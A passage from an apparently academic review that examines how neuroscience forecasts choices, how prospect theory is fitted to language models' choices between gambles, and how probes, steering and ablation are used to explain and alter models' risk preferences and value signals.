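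Whether this does happen is less certain, because the number of songs or projects limits these forecasts, not the number of people. Three campaigns can be ranked in six ways, so a measure with no relation to the calls would get the order right one time in six. With 36 projects, a correlation of 0.35 is statistically significant and one of 0.30 is not, so a brain measure can reach significance when choices that predict almost equally well do not. The brain region that predicts the outcome also varies. If researchers could choose among three regions, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one would appear to work is about 14%. A stronger design compares methods on the same material. Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues did this in 2015 with 37 television advertisements. They found that adding fMRI data, chiefly activity in the ventral striatum, to questionnaires improved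 predictions of how far each advertisement raised sales more than adding eye tracking, heart rate or scalp recordings did.

In 2015 Noahpinion could not name a successful contribution of neuroscience to economics, and these forecasts answer that complaint only in part. They do help where data on choices are missing, as Bernheim had asked. In 2014 he, Camerer, Alec Smith and Antonio Rangel recorded people's brain responses to foods they only looked at, and used them to predict which foods they would choose. They also made predictions for new foods and new people. So a scan can reveal a person's preferences to some extent without that person making a choice, although the researchers still needed other choices to learn what the brain responses meant.

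None of this favours one theory of choice over another. An accumbens signal that forecasts which films get funded is equally consistent with expected utility theory, prospect theory and a rule of thumb, and Gul and Pesendorfer could accept every forecast without giving up a premise. The parietal scans of Barretto-García and colleagues come closer to testing a theory, because the theory of noisy numbers predicted the link they found between the brain measure and caution, while a fixed utility curve does not. To show that the scans were needed, a researcher would still have to find that they improve the prediction of caution after accounting for how well each person judged magnitudes.

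## Whether language models choose as prospect theory describes

Researchers can fit prospect theory to anything that answers questions about gambles, and in the last few years they have fitted it to large language models. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The researcher asks the model to choose between two options, such as $10 for certain and an even chance of $20. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because the same question can get different answers, the researcher asks it many times and counts how often the model picks each option. A computer then finds the exponent of the value function (α), the loss aversion (λ) and the weighting parameter (γ) that best reproduce these counts, much as it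 does for a person's choices.

### Thirty-five lotteries, in numbers and in words

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists designed for a survey in Vietnam. In one series, the safer option pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise. The riskier option pays a large prize with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise, and the large prize rises from $68 to $1,700 over 14 questions. A model that maximised expected value would switch to the riskier option when the prize reached $150. Only seven of the 35 pairs contain losses, so the estimate of λ depends mainly on those seven. The researchers asked each question 256 times. They told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash not to calculate expected values, and told the other models to answer without reasoning.

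They then replaced the percentages with words such as "likely". To find the percentage a word corresponded to in a model's choices, they offered the model either a "likely" $100 or a stated chance of $100, and looked for the percentage at which it picked each option half the time. The table gives λ with numbers and with words in both options. The pseudo-R² is 0 if the theory predicts the choices no better than a coin toss and 1 if it predicts them perfectly.

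| Model | λ, numbers | Average error | Pseudo-R² | λ, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 0.13 | 0.23 | – |

Wang and colleagues call a fit reliable if the average error is at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B meet neither criterion. Qwen2.5-7B meets both, but its λ of 0.01 is implausible because it would mean that a loss counts for a hundredth of an equal gain. The values of 0.01 and 4.00 seem to be the lowest and highest that the fitting procedure allowed, so the best fit may lie outside that range.

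Replacing numbers with words changed λ in four of the five models tested, and γ changed too. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74, so the model went from overweighting small chances to underweighting them. But the words did not always describe the same gamble. For Qwen2.5-32B, the replacements listed for 10% and 90% are "somewhat likely" and "almost certain", which the model had treated as 46% and 97.5%. Wang and colleagues scaled such pairs to add up to 100%, which makes these two 32% and 68%, but the scaled figures were not in the prompt. The prompt described a lottery with only two outcomes, one somewhat likely and the other almost certain, and some of the change in λ may come from that contradiction.

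The words also corresponded to very different probabilities in different models. "Likely" corresponded to a probability of 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, 50% for GPT-5-Mini and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 80% for people. Researchers therefore have to measure what probability the word stands for in a given model before they fit prospect theory to its answers about "likely" gains.

### Newer models and loss aversion

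In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested more recent models in June 2026 and let them reason before answering. Each model faced 90 choices between a sure amount and an even-chance gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12, and repeated the set 30 times with different amounts. Five of the nine models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5) accepted at least 94% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of those worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-70B were less consistent, accepting about 84% and 73% of the better gambles. GPT-4o-mini gambled more than half the time even when the gamble was worse, and no theory fitted Llama 4 Maverick well.

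Across the nine models, λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below most estimates for people. Values slightly above 1 need not mean loss aversion, because most of the models took the sure option when the two expected values were equal. With the amounts in this experiment, a program that maximises expected value and turns down ties accepts exactly the same tosses as one with any λ between 1 and 1.11. GPT-5-nano's λ was significantly above 1 but within this range, at 1.005 to 1.04 depending on how the questions were presented.

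Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each gain or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway between zero and the bottom. When all the amounts appeared in one prompt, the ratings from GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 became almost proportional to the money. The ratings did not reliably improve predictions of the models' choices. If a model has a value function, it is unclear which of these curves represents it.

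### Reasoning and conversational models

Some models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them heavily on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared these reasoning models with conversational ones in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. They also varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for. They showed some gambles as lists of past payoffs to look for something like the description-experience gap.

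The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose much like a program that maximises expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. The second group's answers also depended much more than people's did on the order of the options and on whether they were worded as gains or losses.

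Ge and colleagues then fitted a version of prospect theory with four parameters: α, γ, and two that measure how consistently the language model picks the option with the higher value, one for gains and one for losses. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual choice shares.

| Chooser | Stated probabilities | Lists of past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94–0.98 |
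| Conversational models | 0.55–0.87 | 0.45–0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Prospect theory therefore fits best where there are the fewest departures from expected value for it to explain. These near-perfect fits reveal little, because a wide range of parameter values predicts the same choices in the three pairs. An expected-value maximiser prefers a 33% chance of $100 to a 34% chance of $96, an 80% chance of $5,000 to a certain $3,500, and a 20% chance of $4 to a 10% chance of $7. With undistorted probabilities, any α between about 0.74 and 1.23 gives the same three answers, and distorted probabilities allow other values. Ge and colleagues' main version of the theory fits GPT-5.1 with an α of 0.87, which suggests caution about gains. A more conventional version fits it about equally well with an α of 1.33, which suggests a liking for risk. None of the pairs mixes a gain with a loss, so the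 experiment could not measure loss aversion.

Training seems to matter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs with the conversational models, while a related model of the same size trained for mathematics belongs with the reasoning models. For the stated probabilities, the fit is 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.00 for the mathematics model.

### How the scenario changes the choice

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found no such divide between reasoning and conversational models. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4, one with extended reasoning and one without, on stories about sport, business and international crises. Every story offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two, which all have the same expected value. One version of each story described the points as gains and the other as losses prevented.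 The table gives the share of all five models' decisions that were for either risky option.

| Scenario | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 92% | 11% |
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 33% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |
| Trade route dispute | 12% | 18% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version of each story. The models did take more risk in the loss version of the sporting story and the two military ones, but hardly any more in the business and trade stories, and less in the career story. Payne concludes that the models have learned attitudes to risk from the way people write about each subject.

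But the largest effect has a simpler explanation. In the gain version of the championship story the game is tied, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who cares only about winning should take the certain half-point when tied, because it gives the team the lead, and should gamble when far behind, because half a point wouldn't help. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason for its choice. The two versions describe different situations, unlike the framing task in the brain scans, where keeping $20 of $50 and losing $30 of it were the same outcome.

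The effects disappeared when Payne turned the stories into purely mathematical problems. GPT-4o and o3 then rated all the options equal every time. However, in the worked answers that Payne prints, o3 uses a linear value function. This makes the options equal by definition, so the test was unlikely to show a framing effect.

Payne's results conflict less with those of Ge and colleagues than they seem to. In Payne's stories, the options have equal expected values, so a model that calculates them has to choose based on something else in the text. He reports that o3 got the expected values right in about 85% of the military decisions and still took more risk in the loss versions. In the gambles of Ge and colleagues, one option always had the higher expected value, so a model could choose by calculation alone.

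### Risk attitudes across tasks

Even if a model's λ shifts with the wording, the model may still be generally bolder or more cautious than others. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences by having six models and 100 people steer a drone through wind, decide how urgently a patient needs care, and divide money between safe and volatile assets. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4. In each trial, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. Sun and colleagues measured how boldly each acted at a given level of reported danger.

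Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Leaving it out after seeing the results overstates the agreement, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the orders were random, some set of five models would rank in the same order in all three tasks at most about once in 2,400 experiments.

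The models' consistency across tasks may come from how each one uses the rating scale. Suppose two models treat every patient identically, but one rates a typical case 60 and the other 80. At any given rating, the second will appear bolder, and it will also appear bolder in finance if it gives high ratings there. Sun and colleagues also report that the models cover a much narrower range of attitudes than the people, but six values drawn from the human population would on average span only about half the range of a hundred such values.

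These results are compatible with an unstable λ, because the wording of a question can shift all the models without changing their order. Sun and colleagues also did not fit prospect theory. For a company choosing between two models, the order may be more useful to know.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how much calculation each experiment allowed. Wang and colleagues cut off their open models after eight tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Marks and Vollberg allowed up to 20,000. Even asking for an explanation changes the choices. Ge and colleagues found that asking for one sentence of explanation moved most conversational models closer to expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back.

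A model that tends to pick the first option will look risk-averse if the safe option always comes first. Marks and Vollberg avoided this by putting the gamble first in half of the trials.

Asking one model the same question 256 times is different from asking 256 people, because all the answers come from the same network. The resulting intervals are narrow, but they leave out the effect of rewording the question. Wang and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.21 for Qwen2.5-32B, with an interval from 1.13 to 1.30. When only the riskier option used words, the estimate was 2.01, with an interval from 1.95 to 2.09.

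The models were also trained on text that includes Kahneman and Tversky's questions, which appear in many textbooks along with the answers most people give. Ge and colleagues changed the classic gambles to make memorised answers less likely, but their choice between a 33% chance of $100 and a 34% chance of $96 is a question from 1979 with the prizes divided by 25. A model could reproduce the usual human answer, or the textbook's correction of it, and either would look like a preference.

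*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) showed that a model can readily pick up loss aversion from a text. When GPT-4o was offered coin tosses in which it could win $6 or lose some other amount, its loss aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.09. After it read the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which puts λ at 1.96, its λ rose to 1.79. After an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, it was 1.04. The model was instructed to answer using only the information provided, so it may simply have been following this instruction.

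Another of their experiments did not have this weakness. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B read about an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or inclined to gamble, and then faced the same tosses. Qwen2.5-72B had a λ of 1.74 after reading about loss-averse people and about 0.93 after reading about people inclined to gamble. Whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583 made no difference. GPT-4o's λ varied less, between about 1.07 and 1.24. The experiment shows that models can copy loss aversion from a report in the prompt, but not that they acquired it from reports in their training data, where each is one among billions of documents.

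### Two routes to the same λ

Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated λ from the largest loss a model accepted and the smallest it refused. For example, a model that risks $3 to win $6 but refuses to risk $4 has a λ of 1.75, the average of 6/3 and 6/4. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B is almost exactly the same.

One hypothetical model does what prospect theory describes. It multiplies each loss by 1.75 and compares the result with the $6 gain, so it accepts the $3 toss (5.25 is less than 6) and refuses the $4 one (7 is more than 6). A second model looks up the size of the loss in the report it has just read and does what most people did, without valuing the gain or the loss. In the invented study, half the people accepted the $3 toss and 55% refused the $4 one. If the second model accepts when opinion is evenly split, its choices also give a λ of 1.75.

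A new toss can distinguish the first two models. Offered a gain of $12 against a loss of $6, the first accepts because it weighs the loss as 10.50, which is less than 12. The second refuses because 75% of the people in the report refused to risk $6. But a third model might have learned from its training text that people want a gain of at least 1.75 times the loss, and divide the gain by the loss. It would answer every toss as the first model does, without working out what a toss is worth.

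If prospect theory fits a model's choices well, a researcher can use it to predict the model's answers to similar gambles in the same format, and to compare models that faced identical questions. If the fit also holds for new amounts, a different order and different wording, the researcher can predict answers under those changes too. A good fit does not show that the network represents gains and losses, multiplies the losses by λ or turns probabilities into weights. Ge and colleagues call their fitted theory a "descriptive summary rather than a definitive mechanism".

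These results are also specific to the models tested. Some of the clearest human-like patterns come from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were already old when these studies appeared. The makers of GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 have also since released newer models, which may depart from expected value even less if training continues to favour calculation.

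## Explaining a language model's decisions from its internal activity

A good fit between prospect theory and a language model's answers does not show how the network produces them. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, researchers can examine the network itself. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run it, read every quantity it computes and change any of them. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights private, so the studies in this section use open models, most of them small.

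### Recording, probing and intervening

A language model represents each token of the prompt as a list of a few thousand numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and its values at a given layer the activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

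*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the recording step with a question that offers $10 now or $100 after a week. The researcher runs the model once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and records the activations at the answer letter each time. The difference between the two recordings, averaged over many questions, is a direction in the model's activity from patience to impatience. The two runs also differ in the answer letter, A or B, so the impatient answer has to be A in some questions and B in others.

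A probe is a simple regression that predicts a quantity, such as the value of an option, from the activations:

predicted quantity = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted weights and b is a constant. This method resembles decoding, in which researchers predict a choice or a value from many neurons at once. Model-based fMRI works in the opposite direction, predicting the signal at one point in the brain from a value calculated beforehand.

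To intervene, the researcher adds a direction v to the activations h while the network runs, so that h becomes h + c·v, where c sets the strength. This is called steering. If v has length 1, the researcher can also remove the direction by subtracting (h·v)v from h.

| Step | In a language model | Closest counterpart in brain research |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Every activation, without error | Scans that average over many neurons, or electrodes in a few places |
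| Probe | Predict value or risk from activations | Decode value or choice from recordings |
| Add a direction | Change activity by an exact amount | Electrical stimulation, which excites every cell near the electrode |
| Remove a direction or unit | Reversible and limited to the chosen target | A lesion, which is permanent and rarely confined to one region |

As with the brain, explaining a language model's decision requires intervening on its internal activity, because a probe can succeed on a copy of the decision that has no effect on the output.

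*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) concerns sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite activations as combinations of thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. The paper approximates the effect of an edit Δ to the activations as the average of Δ·∇F, where ∇F measures how fast the output F changes with each activation. For a copy of information that no later layer uses, ∇F is zero, however well the copy predicts the answer. According to the paper, a feature more strongly associated with a behaviour need not have a larger effect on it.

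### Steering risk preferences

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, combined these tools with a method from decision research. They offered the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct two gambles, each with some chance of $0, $50 and $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a new random one, and had the model choose again, for 3,000 choices in all. Suppose the model chooses between any two gambles in proportion to its preference for each, so that if its preference for one is three times as strong, it picks that one 75% of the time. Each gamble will then appear in the chain of chosen gambles in proportion to the model's preference for it. The researchers can therefore use the chain to map the model's preferences without assuming any theory of choice.

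Zhu and colleagues then asked the model, in a separate prompt, how appealing each gamble was, and recorded its activations. They predicted the preferences from these activations with Lasso, a regression that sets many weights to zero, and used the fitted weights as the direction.

The researchers tested the direction on four choices: an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 or a certain $5, and the same two with losses in place of gains. Adding the direction made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A direction built from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. The preference-based method also changed the model's risk ratings for 150 activities, such as bungee jumping.

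This is good evidence that activity related to the model's preferences can change its choices, but the experiment's design limits what else it shows. Zhu and colleagues tried every layer and reported the effect from the layer where it was largest, which probably overstates it. They did not compare their direction with random ones. Each layer also has its own direction, and the best results came from layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, so different directions changed the choices and the ratings.

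The label "risk preference" is also open to question. The regression predicted the strength of the model's preference for a gamble, and the gambles differed in expected value as well as risk. For instance, a guaranteed $100 is both the best gamble on offer and the safest.

The experiment also did not test prospect theory's parameters. No gamble mixed a gain with a loss, so λ could not affect which option was better. If the same value curve and weighting curve apply to gains and losses, changing α or γ makes a chooser bolder with gains and more cautious with losses, or the reverse. A shift towards risk in both cases looks more like a change in a, the general leaning in the rule for coin tosses. Zhu and colleagues compared the preference map with the patterns that expected utility theory and prospect theory predict, and it resembled neither. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, took the risky option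 every time in all four choices, and steering had almost no effect on it.

### Directions that can be read but do not steer

Later studies distinguished more carefully between predicting a model's decisions from its internal activity and changing them by altering that activity. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet but won only 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10% of the bet. After the researchers accounted for the remaining money and the round, a readout of sparse features explained 17% of the variation in how aggressively Gemma-2-9B bet and 11% for Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing the activity along the readout's direction did not change the bets.

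Lee and colleagues then built a second direction from the difference in activity between the model's boldest and most cautious rounds. Adding it raised bets more than adding random directions of the same size. When they removed it, the share of its money that the model bet fell by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in Llama. The comparison somewhat favours this direction because the researchers intervened in the layers where it had the largest effect.

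A failure to steer can also be hard to interpret. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, in which people take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction at layer 18 distinguished prompts about paper outcomes from prompts about settled ones, including prompts the researchers had not used to find it. Steering along it raised the average bet by only 7 to 15 francs on a scale from 1 to 1,000, whether the researchers added the direction or subtracted it.

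Walsh and Barkett conclude that being able to read a signal inside a model does not show that the model relies on it. They are right, but their experiment does not show that the model ignores the signal. In a check, adding the direction raised the share of prompts that the model classified as settled from 14% to only about 20%. Because the intervention hardly changed the model's judgement of whether an outcome is settled, it is a weak test of whether that judgement affects the model's bets.

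A direction's effect also depends on its source. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built "risk" directions in nine ways in four models. They measured the effect on two games, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon, and on two questionnaires about personality and risk-taking. The table counts the combinations of method, model and test in which a direction had a clearly larger effect than random directions.

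| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour in the games | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instructions seem to affect both, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities. Directions built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. A researcher would find a different "risk representation" depending on whether they started with descriptions or choices. The one from descriptions would change what the model reports about itself, and the one from choices would change what it does in one game.

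Conversely, a model's decision can depend on information that the labelled features do not register. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) selected features that responded to sentences about risk and recorded their activity while a model worked through financial documents. When the model read a fact about risk in a short document, these features were about 60 times as active as when it read a neutral fact. When the model made its decision, their activity did not differ between documents with a risk fact and documents with a neutral one, even where the decisions did, so the information must have reached the decision in a form that these features missed.

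### The closest counterpart to subjective value

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a signal similar to the one neuroscientists seek in the vmPFC. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story. They calculated a utility for each task from many such choices, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the activations. In Gemma, predicted and actual utilities correlated at 0.87 for new tasks and at 0.83 for tasks on topics the probe had not seen.

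The probe might just be detecting popular topics. To check this, the researchers trained a second probe on a separate network that encodes only the content of text. They then told Gemma to play an evil character. The first probe, which had rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, now rated harmful tasks higher, but the text-based probe still rated harmless tasks higher. Gilg and colleagues also added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Varying the strength from one extreme to the other raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%, while random directions had no effect.

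Few brain studies combine prediction, controls and intervention in a comparable way. The direction may still represent something broader than preference, since it also separated true statements from false ones. Steering worked best at layer 23 and prediction at layer 32. The options were tasks, without amounts of money or probabilities, so the utilities could come from a chooser who follows expected utility theory, prospect theory or neither.

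Steering also shows how a network behaves after a researcher has changed it, which may differ from how it normally chooses. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies a model picking a number between 1 and 30, a choice with no wrong answer. It traces how an imposed change in preference passes through later computation, but does not identify where the model's usual preferences come from or the minimal circuit that produces them.

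Researchers can test whether a network needs certain activity by removing it. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for units whose activity predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, and called them "value neurons". They set the top 1% of these units to zero in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75% to 20%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect. In a related test, recall of facts hardly changed.

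The name comes from neuroscience, but "value" here means the chance of a correct answer, not the worth of a gamble to a chooser. The difference between mathematics and recall may also come from answer length. If damage lowers the chance of getting each step right to 95%, a one-step answer is correct 95% of the time and a 20-step solution only 36%. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, partly because the units they selected may overlap with units with unusually large activations.

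### Centaur

Another approach trains a network to reproduce human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals.

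Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had left out of its training. Centaur gave the responses these people made an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, including a version of prospect theory. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in a familiar task with a new story, a task with an extra option, and logic problems of a kind absent from the training data.

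They then used Centaur's activations to predict fMRI signals from people learning by trial and error which choices lead to reward. These predictions were better than those from Llama, although Centaur's training data contained no brain scans. The published comparison used a network of the same design with random weights as a control.

The match suggests that training on choices gives a network more of the information that the brain carries during the task. It is much weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. Suppose a brain region and a network layer both carry information about whether the last choice won a reward. The layer will predict the region's activity even if the person then updates a value and the network looks up what people usually do after a win. A random network is also a weak baseline, because it has learned nothing about the task.

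Many critics accept Centaur's predictions but not Binz and colleagues' conclusions. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A later study, reported in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, suggests that the model had memorised patterns.

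*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them. Musslick (2025) finds that Centaur does not yet simulate participants reliably either, but points out that a simulator does not have to explain anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein without modelling how the protein folds.

Binz and colleagues propose a use for Centaur that avoids most of this criticism. In a case study, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple, readable model predicted badly, and used them to improve the simple model until it predicted as well as Centaur. Peterson and colleagues had used neural networks in a similar way to identify terms missing from prospect theory. The simple model then provides the explanation, and researchers use the large model to measure how much remains unexplained.

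### One network, several explanations

Many obstacles from brain research disappear in a language model. Measurements of its internal activity have no five-second delay and don't average over thousands of cells. A researcher can run a prompt twice, changing one number the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. The choice is also easier to measure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the scores that a model gives its possible answers in a single run as a measure of utility, which economists normally have to estimate from many choices. The scores are exact, but treating them as utility is an interpretation, since a bias toward the letter A would also raise the score of an answer labelled A.

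The microprocessor in Jonas and Kording's test was hard to understand even with complete access to it. Complete access to a network can also leave more than one explanation of how it works. Suppose a network detects whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. One pair of units computes "at least one" and "both", and subtracts the second result from the first. Another pair computes "A without B" and "B without A", and adds the results. If the network's output is the average of the two pairs' results, a researcher who isolates either pair will find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly.

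In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network can have more than one valid explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. By the field's own standards, more than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour, and more than one algorithm could match its internal activity. Larger networks have many more candidates, too many to list.

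It is debatable how much this matters, and Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that keeps working on new prompts may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a model. But it isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the model multiplies losses by λ, because two circuits can produce the same output even if only one of them does this. Testing explanations against several kinds of evidence rules some out but may still leave more than one.

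*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the problem of false positives. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Similarly, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

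A probe with 3,584 weights can usually fit any set of labels for 1,000 prompts, including random ones, so researchers have to test it on new prompts. Even then, it may succeed on an untrained network, because random layers pass on much of the information in the prompt. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network learned to compute it or uses it to choose. Researchers can also test random directions, as in the experiments by Lee, Kocielnik and Gilg and their colleagues, to check whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as the direction they are studying.

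No control of this kind tests whether researchers have labelled a direction correctly. They say it represents risk, value or loss because they used that concept to build it. A probe trained on G − 2L will also correlate with G − L, as a brain region's activity does, and reading every unit does not show which of the two a researcher should have looked for.

### From brains to machines

Suppose that neuroscientists proved that some group of neurons computes prospect-theory value and that people's choices depend on it. One might expect a language model that makes similar choices to work the same way, if brains and networks face the same problems. Xu and colleagues offer an argument of this type for value signals. For an ideal chooser of a certain kind, the probability π of taking an action a satisfies

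log π(a) = (Q(a) − V)/τ

where Q(a) is the value of the action, V the value of the situation as a whole, and τ the amount of randomness. They infer that a network which chooses well may also carry information about value, though they offer this as motivation and not as proof.

The equation does not show that the network represents V or the value of any action, because only the differences between actions affect the choice. The same is true of the learned tendencies that Hayden and Niv propose for the brain.

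Efficient coding is a more promising common cause, because it could benefit any system with limited precision. If a network had limited precision and was trained mostly on very low and very high probabilities, it might develop the human weighting curve for the same reason people do. A researcher could look for both conditions in the network directly, for example by training copies on different ranges of probabilities. The brain recording would have suggested this hypothesis, but it wouldn't be evidence that the hypothesis holds for the network.

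There are also good reasons to expect language models and people to use different mechanisms. A language model learns from text by people who dislike losses, so it can reproduce their caution without any limit on its precision and without valuing anything, much as Qwen2.5-72B seemed to copy loss aversion from an invented report. Ge and colleagues found that the fitted value and weighting parameters of most models were comparable to people's, but, as with λ, similar parameters can come from different procedures. In Marr's terms, two systems can compute the same thing in different ways. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this objection to Centaur, arguing that a system that thinks and one that does not may look equivalent if judged only by their output.

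A proven brain correlate would therefore give a researcher little more than a reason to look for the same quantity in a machine. The researcher would still have to test for it in the network, for example by finding a direction in the network's activity that tracks the possible loss in a coin toss and doubling its strength. If the model multiplies losses by λ there, and it used to accept a toss when the gain was more than 1.5 times the loss, it should now accept only when the gain is more than 3 times the loss. Its choices between gains should stay the same. None of the studies above ran this experiment, although the open models they used would allow it.
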